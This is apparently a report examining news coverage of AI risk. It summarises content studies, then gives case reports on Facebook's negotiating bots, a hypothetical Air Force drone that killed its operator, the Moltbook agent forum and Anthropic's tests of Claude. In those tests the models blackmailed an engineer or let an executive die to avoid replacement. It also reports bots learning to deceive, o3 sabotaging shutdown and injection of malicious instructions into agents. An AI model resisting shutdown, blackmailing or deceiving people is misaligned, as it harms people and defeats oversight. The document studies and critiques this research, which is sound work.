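Piper and Pearman compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models judge the tone. About 33 percent of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. But about 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so much of the negativity in North American AI coverage may reflect the tone of North American news in general.

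That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the articles on other subjects were rejects from the search for AI stories, not a random sample of news. The published instructions also told the models to judge how each article presented AI, which makes little sense for articles about something else. The contrast between regions is weak too, because one of the two outlets representing China is the state-owned China Daily.

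### Extinction and other dangers

If the press spreads doom, a large share of its coverage of AI's harms should be about extinction. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to identify negative effects of AI, which it found in 16,312 of them. The table shows the share of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several.

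| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election fakes, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Breaches of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, non-consensual sexual images |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
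| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six, behind everyday harms by a wide margin. The ranking covers only the categories that the software could recognise reasonably well, so its rank might differ on a fuller list. Existential risk appears in less than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles, including those that report no harms. It is most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent of the articles reporting harms, and least common in Africa.

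These figures are evidence against the idea that doom dominates the news, but they don't settle whether there is too much of it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might think 7 percent is far too little, while someone who considers the idea a fantasy would object to even 1 percent. The count also gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a sentence near the end of an article about office software.

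*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered six countries and used a different list of risks to sort 12,385 articles reporting harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles, 37 percent of the American ones and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared most often in the Australian articles, at 39 percent, and least often in the American ones, at 31 percent.

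The study also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 25 percent of those from left-biased ones. Both groups' stories counted as "discrimination", but their readers would hardly agree on what the problem is. The right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the American founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. The left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

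Malicious use followed a similar pattern, at 43 percent on the right and 36 percent on the left, with each side worried about propaganda from the other. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was less common on the right, at 26 percent in right-biased outlets and 37 percent in left-biased ones. But the highest figure for this category, 40 percent, came from outlets that the website places just right of centre, so coverage doesn't change steadily from left to right. The right-biased group is also small, with fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles.

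In the 27-country study, extinction appeared slightly more often in right-biased outlets' articles on harms (9.1 percent) than in left-biased outlets' (6.8 percent). The American examples fit this pattern. When covering the safety of AI systems, right-biased outlets tended to write about mass harm and the loss of control over civilisation, while left-biased outlets tended to write about how easily people could get round ChatGPT's safeguards.

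### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Fewer counts cover the past two years. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing both an AI term and a risk term. The share of the newspaper's articles containing both was 0.31 percent in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025, about 25 times as high.

The rise is less dramatic than it sounds. Business news is full of words like "risk", "fear", "doubt" and "crisis", so as more articles mention AI for any reason, more of them will pass this test. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics by computer and read the 20 most typical of each. Only 165 of these 360 articles discussed harm from AI at any length. One article that passed the test was about Harvard's endowment. It discussed threats to university funding and mentioned AI only in a remark about the "beneficial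 use of artificial intelligence" at MIT. The 360 articles weren't a random sample, so the proportion of false hits among all the articles could be higher or lower.

*AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) coded 498 articles by hand and found that 47 percent were positive and 32 percent neutral. It recommended that journalists give more space to barriers, limitations and companies that don't use AI. The study covered only AI in Danish companies, a subject on which one would expect good news.

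CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. It describes a shift in how the media present AI, from a productivity tool to strategic infrastructure. CARMA monitors the media for paying clients and wrote the report partly to advise communications staff, so the report deserves more caution than an academic count.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically tracks harmful events in AI news. By the end of June 2026 it listed about 16,000 incidents and hazards. According to the OECD, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Critics making either complaint about the press could cite this finding.

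The monitor also shows how an automatic count can be too high. It lists as a hazard a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools spot people in danger of drowning. No accident had occurred. The software's explanation was that the system could prevent harm or, if it failed, lead to harm, which is true of most safety equipment.

All four counts stop before the extinction warnings of September 2026, so they can't show whether existential risk still has such a small share of the news.

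### Why the counts disagree

The choice of outlets can reverse a result. Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles from three newspapers, and more of them stressed AI's benefits than its costs. Nearly half came from the Wall Street Journal, the most positive of the three. Without the Journal, 46 percent of the articles stressed costs and 34 percent stressed benefits.

Paywalls also affect which articles researchers study. Several of the largest older studies relied mainly on the New York Times, but Ryazanov and colleagues left it out because it requires a subscription. For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls.

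Search terms matter just as much. Piper and Pearman searched their 12 outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. AI was a central topic in fewer than one in five. Researchers who keep all the passing mentions will find that most AI news is bland, while those who also require a word such as "threat" will find only news about threats, because their search excludes everything else.

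Some researchers read only headlines. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) measures "AI anxiety" in European and American newspapers from their headlines. Roe and Perkins studied 671 British headlines from early 2023 and found that they alternated between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. This is a reasonable way to study what people see as they scroll, but it can mislead about the articles. The headline "AI agent covered up its own mistakes" is more alarming than a story that goes on to describe a simulation. A headline can also be milder than its article. The Wall Street Journal's "The Best Ways to Ask ChatGPT Questions" sounds like an advice column, but Shen counted it as risk coverage because the text explains how some ways of asking produce more bias and more wrong answers.

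The two complaints can be true of the same article. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could end humanity, researchers will count the story as both led by industry and about extinction. João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for patterns that counting sources or risks would miss in coverage by the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less plain hype than critics claim, but all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. All three also compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks that presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more room to people who want to resist AI.

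That is a judgment about whom the coverage helped, which a content analysis can't test. Nor can it test the claim in the title of Nielsen's article that uncritical news helps build up hype, because the studies he cites examined articles, not their readers. Someone who reads cheerful AI news in the Wall Street Journal every morning may become enthusiastic about AI, or may come to suspect the newspaper of advertising it.

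## Case reports of overstated stories: Facebook's bots, the Air Force drone and Moltbook

Content analyses count articles but rarely compare them with their sources. A case report makes that comparison for a single story.

A case report can show how an error spread, but not how common such errors are, because people write case reports about stories that went wrong and nobody keeps a list of the AI stories that reporters got right. It also can't show what readers came to believe, since people share a headline about a killer drone for many reasons, including that they find it funny.

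The three stories here made claims that went beyond the evidence, unlike reports of real tests that merely lost their context.

### Facebook's negotiating bots, 2017

In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI laboratory trained pairs of chatbots to negotiate how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own values for the items, which the other couldn't see, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a bot practises and the training strengthens whatever earned it more points.

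The bots earned points for the deal they reached, not for the quality of their English. When both bots learned at the same time, their messages drifted away from ordinary language. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn while its partner stayed fixed, and regularly added more training on human negotiations. The paper mentions this only briefly, in describing its training methods.

The phrase that made the story famous came from Facebook's own blog post about the research, where the company wrote that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The paper had called this only "divergence from human language". Sumner and colleagues found similar exaggeration in university press releases. Facebook's exaggeration was mild, though. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, later told the fact-checking site Snopes that the bots did have a simple language "in some sense",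 but that this was neither important nor particularly surprising.

The World Economic Forum soon put the new language in a headline, *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017), though the article explained that the researchers had simply adjusted their model. In mid-July the magazine Fast Co. Design ran a longer report, with a sample of the bots' conversation ("Balls have zero to me to me to me"). One of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, explained in the report that a bot might repeat a word five times to ask for five of something, much as groups of people invent shorthand. Snopes found no fear-mongering in this report, which is a little generous, because the report also contained the line "Then they stopped it". Slashdot chose that line for its summary in *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*.

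About two weeks later, the story reached the popular press. The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). Gizmodo quoted another headline, "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The paper reported that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language".

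A design choice had become a panic, but the shutdown wasn't pure invention. Lewis told Snopes that "we stopped those experiments" and changed the method. The headline of TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) is therefore almost defensible word by word, but "after" leaves readers to supply a reason for the shutdown. They can find one in the story of Frankenstein, whose maker is horrified by what he has made. Another headline in Gizmodo's collection was "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" In a blog post that autumn, *Kind of fake news on artificial intelligence*, jlibovicky (2017) argued that the media turn to science fiction whenever a story fits it.

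Another finding in the paper arguably deserved the attention more. Some bots feigned interest in an item worthless to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Lewis and colleagues wrote, in italics, that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The Independent mentioned the tactic, but low down in its story.

Corrections came quickly. On 1 August the BBC published a sceptical account, which the radio station Citi 97.3 FM reposted as *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017). The Register published its rebuttal the same day. The Drum then reported on the debunking in *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), which traced a day of alarming British headlines to a single Facebook blog post from June. In India, where news agencies had also carried the story, BOOM published a timeline and explained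 that the researchers had only reprogrammed the bots. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

TheBlaze cited a story in The Independent as its source. That story notes in parentheses that the researchers had not panicked, but TheBlaze's opening paragraphs repeat the report of the shutdown without that note.

Four years later, the false version was circulating again. Sorokopud (2021), in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, found recent posts that had gained hundreds of interactions, often with pictures of scary-looking robots. Readers can mistake an undated post for news at any time, and the corrections are in the archives for August 2017. The episode has become a cautionary tale among scholars. *If software is narrative*, a study of the early chatbot ELIZA, opens with it.

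### The drone that killed its operator, 2023

In the drone case, the error was already in the source. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* covered the Royal Aeronautical Society's May 2023 conference in London. Near the end of the long article, it described a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In his account, an AI-enabled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had to give final approval. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator because the refusal kept it from scoring. The trainers then penalized it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using to stop it.

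Hamilton presented this as something the Air Force had done, saying, according to the article, "We were training it in simulation." Robinson and Bridgewater put the example under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" and remarked that it seemed to come from a science fiction thriller. That resemblance might have been a reason to check the story.

The story spread when people posted snippets of the article on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). One tweet, shared hundreds of times, began "The Air Force trained an AI drone to destroy SAM sites" (surface-to-air missile sites). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces the tweet's text, which does not include the word "simulation". Readers had to look at the attached screenshot to learn that nobody had died.

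Hamilton described a thought experiment as if it were a test, saying "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat". Vice kept the word "simulated" in its first headline, "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". Others dropped it. TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, included the death but not the simulation, although the article below it did mention one.

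This time, writers made the comparison with fiction themselves. The War Zone compared the drone anecdote to the Terminator films. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* adapted a speech from the first film for its subheading: "it can't be bargained with, it can't be reasoned with". *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that the YouTuber Philip DeFranco told viewers in an Instagram video about a drone that "had a mind of its own".

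The drone in Hamilton's anecdote did what its points rewarded, which didn't require a mind of its own. The anecdote illustrates well the kind of badly chosen goal that worries many researchers. Telling it as a story of machine rebellion made a scoring mistake look like deliberate disobedience.

On 2 June the Society added a note to its article. Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Navy Times (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation".

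The denial deserves some scrutiny too. The correction rests on the word of Hamilton and the Air Force, who both had reason to want the story gone. Stefanek also said that Hamilton's comments had probably been "taken out of context", but "We were training it in simulation" is hard to read as a description of a thought experiment in any context. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run or find out where the thought experiment came from. It concluded that there was no evidence the incident had happened as first described. This doesn't prove that it never happened, but it does mean the headlines were unsupported.

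The main outlets carried the correction within a day or so, but sometimes worded it poorly. Vice changed its headline to "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test". The Guardian's version survives in a repost, RNA News' *US Air Force colonel ‘misspoke’ about drone killing pilot*. A reader skimming that headline could conclude that a drone did kill a pilot and that a colonel had described it badly. The headline also called the operator a pilot. LADbible's *AI controlled military drone 'kills' its human operator in simulation test* (Harker, 2023), from the afternoon of 2 June, put the denial in the subheading and left the killing in the headline.

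Copies were harder to correct than articles. *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (Dillard, 2023) shows that a screenshot of Vice's original headline was still on Instagram on 6 June, and prints it together with the new one. The blogger Simon Willison added an update to the passage he had quoted and now describes it as a thought experiment (Willison, 2023), but a copy of the Society's article that a reader saved on the service Readwise has no correction. TweakTown's headline was still up in May 2026, with the Air Force's denial well down the page.

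These are individual examples, not systematic measurements. Fact checkers sometimes noted how often people had shared the false claim, but not how many of those people later saw the correction.

### Moltbook, 2026

The Moltbook story has no single original document. Moltbook is an online forum, similar to Reddit, that opened in late January 2026 and was meant only for AI agents. A person sets up an agent with software called OpenClaw, and the agent visits the forum every few hours to read and post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that the agents are not fully autonomous, because people write the files that define their behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, one man's agent, AI-Noon, reminds him of Islamic prayer times and posts in the style of a Muslim jurist.

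Moltbook also gave agents suggested topics. Within days the forum had a mock religion called Crustafarianism, posts whose authors claimed to be conscious, and manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

Most people first saw these posts in screenshots on social media. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also found it astonishing. Articles followed, such as Tom's Guide's *From praising us to planning our downfall*, which has a section on "Plotting against humans". But one of Moltbook's suggestions to the agents was to "start a discussion about AI/agent life".

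In the Moltbook case, the missing detail was who had come up with the posts. Readers assumed that the machines had, and familiar stories about machines awakening and rebelling gave them an explanation. The idea of a secret machine language, from the 2017 Facebook story, also returned. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that several viral posts about agents wanting to talk in private seem to have been advertisements for commercial services.

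The corrections began within days. The security firm Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that the site's roughly 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that a person could post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of AI takeover for years and so had no obvious reason to play the story down.

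*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks to estimate how much of the content people wrote or prompted. Li reasoned that an agent posts at regular intervals when it runs on its own schedule and at irregular ones when a person prompts it. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

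| Timing of posts | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts with five or more posts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| In between | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1) | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These figures cover only 9,838 accounts, because the other 82 percent had posted too rarely to classify. The results also depend on the method. An earlier version of the study, which Euronews (2026) reported, put 27 percent of accounts in the regular group and 37 percent in the irregular one.

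Irregular timing is also weak evidence of a human author. An agent that runs on a laptop will post irregularly if its owner closes the lid at night. "Human-influenced" could mean that a person typed the post, or only that they told the agent to write something. Li had no accounts of known authorship to use as a check.

Li relied instead on a shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. He contradicts himself about which accounts came back first. In one passage it was the irregular accounts, and in another it was the regular ones, because they supposedly needed no reconnecting. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, since he gives it as 44 hours but his start and end times are almost 68 hours apart.

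Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. This is limited evidence, because he could classify only four of the six accounts by their timing, and four accounts picked at random from the table would have had about an even chance of including none with regular timing. He also took the polish of the first post about consciousness as a sign that a human wrote it, but language models often write polished posts.

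The manifestos matter most for the claim that machines were plotting. The first manifesto came from an account in the unclear group. Li argues that humans were involved, citing a fall in anti-human content from 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown to 0.06 percent afterwards, when some owners had not reconnected. But people may equally have grown bored with the joke, or the agents may have had fewer such posts to imitate. Even before the shutdown, at the height of the excitement, Li's keyword search found hostility to humanity in fewer than one post in 200.

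People certainly wrote or steered some of Moltbook's most famous posts, and probably many others, but nobody has a reliable figure for the whole site. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who had exposed weaknesses in Moltbook, called it "close to impossible to measure" in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which studied claims about identity on Moltbook, did not check that the accounts were non-human. It also had no human forum for comparison, so it could not show whether people discussing AI would have posted much the same things.

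The correction spread widely and fast. Fortune (2026) quoted Stewart's doubts on 6 February, and the entertainment outlet Complex soon repeated MIT Technology Review's phrase "AI theater" in *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It*.

The claim that humans were behind Moltbook's activity also became stronger as it spread. According to Euronews, Li's findings suggested "a genuine mixture of autonomous and human-prompted activity". The abstract of his February paper called the viral narratives "overwhelmingly human-driven". Complex reported that people were responsible for the majority of the most viral content, which may be true but goes beyond what anyone had measured.

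Both versions of the story were about who wrote the posts, a question that matters less for security. Wiz could access about 1.5 million tokens that prove an agent's identity, and an attacker with one could post as someone else's agent or feed it malicious instructions. *When Agents Talk* describes such attacks and notes that they work whether a person or a machine sends them, because the agents "are designed to be trusting".

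## Case report: the Claude blackmail test

Unlike the Air Force's drone simulation, the blackmail test took place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it and published the numbers. The company described the test in May 2025, tried it on other companies' models that June, and offered an explanation for the results in May 2026. Each announcement led to a round of news coverage.

### May 2025: 84 percent

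The test first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, where it took up three paragraphs in a document of about 120 pages. Testers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

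Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. When the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, Claude resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic gave a figure only for the same-values version.

Anthropic added that Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers had left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" and concluded that the model's troubling behaviour was not a major new risk.

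"Rare" and "84 percent" are compatible descriptions. The behaviour was rare in that the testers had to work hard to find a situation that produced it, and once they had found one, it occurred 84 percent of the time. Similarly, a tyre maker could report that its tyres rarely skid and that they skidded in 84 percent of runs on a track it had covered with ice.

Most of the first headlines left out the test conditions. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's New AI Model Turns To Blackmail*, said that Claude "frequently tries to blackmail developers". The headline of BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* doesn't mention a test, although the article explains that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and quotes the words "rare and difficult to elicit". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and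 blackmail* mentioned that the model tried less drastic measures first, but not that the testers had made sure these couldn't work. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that the model can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". Researchers have tested how this kind of wording affects readers.

The boldest headline, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* in Entrepreneur magazine (Shibu, 2025), turned a rate from one test into a prediction about the reader. The article did give the two options, but it said the 84 percent was "much higher" than the rate for previous models, whereas Anthropic had written only that it was higher. Fortune paired a dramatic headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), with a careful article that called the test "fictional and highly contrived".

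Anthropic was more worried about early versions of the model obeying harmful instructions, including requests to help plan terrorist attacks. It wrote that many of its most concerning findings were about this problem, which it said it had largely fixed. Fortune mentioned this further down in its article, but the blackmail made a better story, with a plot close to that of *2001*.

### June 2025: 96 percent

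On 20 June Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covers 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that monitors a company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex reads that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day, and that Kyle is having an affair.

In the main version, the testers also gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a global outlook, which the replacement system shared. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and the replacement was simply better at the same job. The testers ran each version 100 times with each model. The table shows how often eight of the 16 models resorted to blackmail.

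| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The rates also varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rarely resorted to blackmail unless they were assigned a goal. Four of the 16 models never did so without one, although an Anthropic researcher had posted in May that blackmail appeared in all leading models "regardless of what goals they're given". The BBC and Entrepreneur both quoted that post. Llama 4 Maverick didn't resort to blackmail in either version, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent.

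When the testers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. When they restored both and told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent. That is a large drop, but 37 percent is still high for a model that had been directly told not to do this.

In another scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94 percent.

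The study contains several caveats. The testers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models more likely to misbehave. They also put the important facts close together, which may have created what they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. A model that has learned from stories may expect the affair to matter. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

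The scenario with the trapped executive produced the second round's most alarming headlines, such as FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. FOX 29 also quoted Anthropic's explanation that the models did this when "we closed off ethical options". Elon Musk responded "Yikes", and his company had made one of the 16 models tested.

### How the two figures merged

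Fortune's story about the June study, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), described the May scenario, with its engineer and its two options, and then gave the June rates as the results of "the same test". But the 96 percent came from a different prompt, in which the model had a goal to defend. The closest match to May's 84 percent is the 86 percent in the right-hand column of the table, because in both cases the replacement was more capable and had no conflicting aims. The model was the same in both months, but a reader who saw 84 percent in May and 96 percent in June might think Claude had got worse.

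Anthropic had encouraged the confusion by presenting the June study as "the full story behind that finding" and retelling the May experiment with an executive in place of the engineer.

Nolan also wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79 percent. It was the lowest of the five models in the chart at the top of Anthropic's post, but seven of the 16 models tested had lower rates. In *Anthropic finds*, published on the technology site Dataconomy, Çelebi (2025) mistook a share of runs for a share of models, reporting that "96% of top AI models" chose blackmail.

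The higher number is still quoted. In its short public post *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Anthropic wrote that earlier models had blackmailed "up to 96% of the time". This is correct for the June test, but it gives only the highest rate in the table.

### Chimps, actors and blackmailers

Some readers took the test as a warning. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) noted that worries about "rogue AI" had for years belonged mostly to science fiction, but that essentially every model in the study had been willing to attempt blackmail. Some officials have also cited the test.

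In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute thought that much of this kind of research couldn't support strong claims. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which excited researchers. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of 16 signs asking for an orange.

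Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming. It relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and used words such as "willing" and "pretending" that the evidence didn't support. They also suspected that sinister cover stories made ordinary results look alarming. For example, nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered between two desserts after being told to recommend one but also told that the other was better.

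Critics objected that the blackmail test ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It therefore provides little evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation. They compared a language model to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone after the show.

The complaint about missing controls applies less to the blackmail test than to some of the other studies the critics discuss. The June study included a control that removed the model's motive, and the blackmail disappeared. But this also removed the story of a threatened machine that the model might have been continuing, so the control can't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or playing a part.

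Comparing the model to an actor is less reassuring than it sounds, because actors know when they are on stage and a model may not. An agent connected to a real email account sends a real threat even if it is only playing the part of a blackmailer.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) made a related argument in *Position*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference. They call studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, "anthropomorphic misalignment research", and they ask that the evidence match the kind of claim. The transcripts can support the claim that Claude wrote a threat in 84 percent of runs, because that claim is about behaviour. Showing that Claude did it because it wanted to survive would need evidence of what goes on inside the model. Entrepreneur went straight from the behaviour to this cause when it used the phrase "Self-Preservation"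 in its headline.

Gupta and colleagues cite a case in which the human-sounding explanation held up poorly. Researchers reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a later investigation traced much of this to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish a task. Gupta and colleagues also showed that some measurements are fragile. When they rescored the same answers from another kind of experiment using different settings for the software judge, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Anthropic also used a language model to classify its transcripts, although a threat to expose an affair is fairly easy to recognise. Gupta and colleagues say they neither dismiss such findings nor reject human terms altogether.

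Anthropic had answered part of this criticism in advance. It wrote that its research "in no way suggested" that models tend to blackmail people spontaneously, and that the purpose of such tests is to find problems before they cause harm. In a later follow-up, Anthropic said it aimed to find "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats. Once testers have seen an agent alter records, for example, other developers can measure the same failure and build safeguards against it. This is a good defence of running the tests, but it doesn't justify reading 84 percent as a forecast.

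A commenter on the version of *Agentic Misalignment* posted to the forum LessWrong went further, suggesting that models may eagerly take unethical actions "in scenarios we haven't elicited yet". That is possible, but no test result could rule it out.

Anthropic's best reply to the charge that the test was contrived is another experiment, in which testers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model stated that the situation was real in 21.4 percent of 500 runs, and it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of those. When it stated that it was in an evaluation, it resorted to blackmail in only 6.5 percent of runs. More realistic tests might therefore produce more blackmail.

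But just raising the question seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. Even if Claude had blackmailed Kyle every time it left the question open, the total would have been about 30 percent of runs, far below the rates in the table. And, as Anthropic acknowledged, what a model says may not be what drives its behaviour. A model immersed in a role might say the situation is real because its character would.

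### Advertising, or honesty with a price

A more cynical reading is that the test was marketing. A program cunning enough to blackmail an engineer sounds powerful, and Anthropic could seem trustworthy for reporting its own model's misconduct. The June study embarrassed Anthropic's competitors as well.

Still, the finding would have been an unusual advertisement, because Anthropic put it on page 27, described the behaviour as rare and judged that it posed no major new risk. Anthropic also later released the code of the June experiments so that others could check them. The company may well have liked some of the attention, but its motives can't be determined from published documents, and the finding could be true even if it benefited the company.

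The attention also led to a backlash on social media. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported that some people said the results of Anthropic's safety tests made them distrust both the model and the company. She thought other companies would probably become less open about their own models to avoid the same reaction.

This is plausible but unproven. Goldman pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. The blackmail headlines can't have caused either, because they came later. Anthropic published a larger and more alarming study within a month of them, although a company that markets itself on safety may not be typical. A proper test would compare how promptly and fully several companies report their safety tests before and after a period of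 bad press.

Keeping quiet doesn't fully protect a company, because outsiders can test its models. The same month, Palisade Research, an independent group, announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. The June study reported misbehavior in models from several companies. A company that publishes first can at least describe the test conditions in its own words, though few people read them. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that people who need such information, himself included, are "a minority in the world".

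### May 2026: blaming the stories

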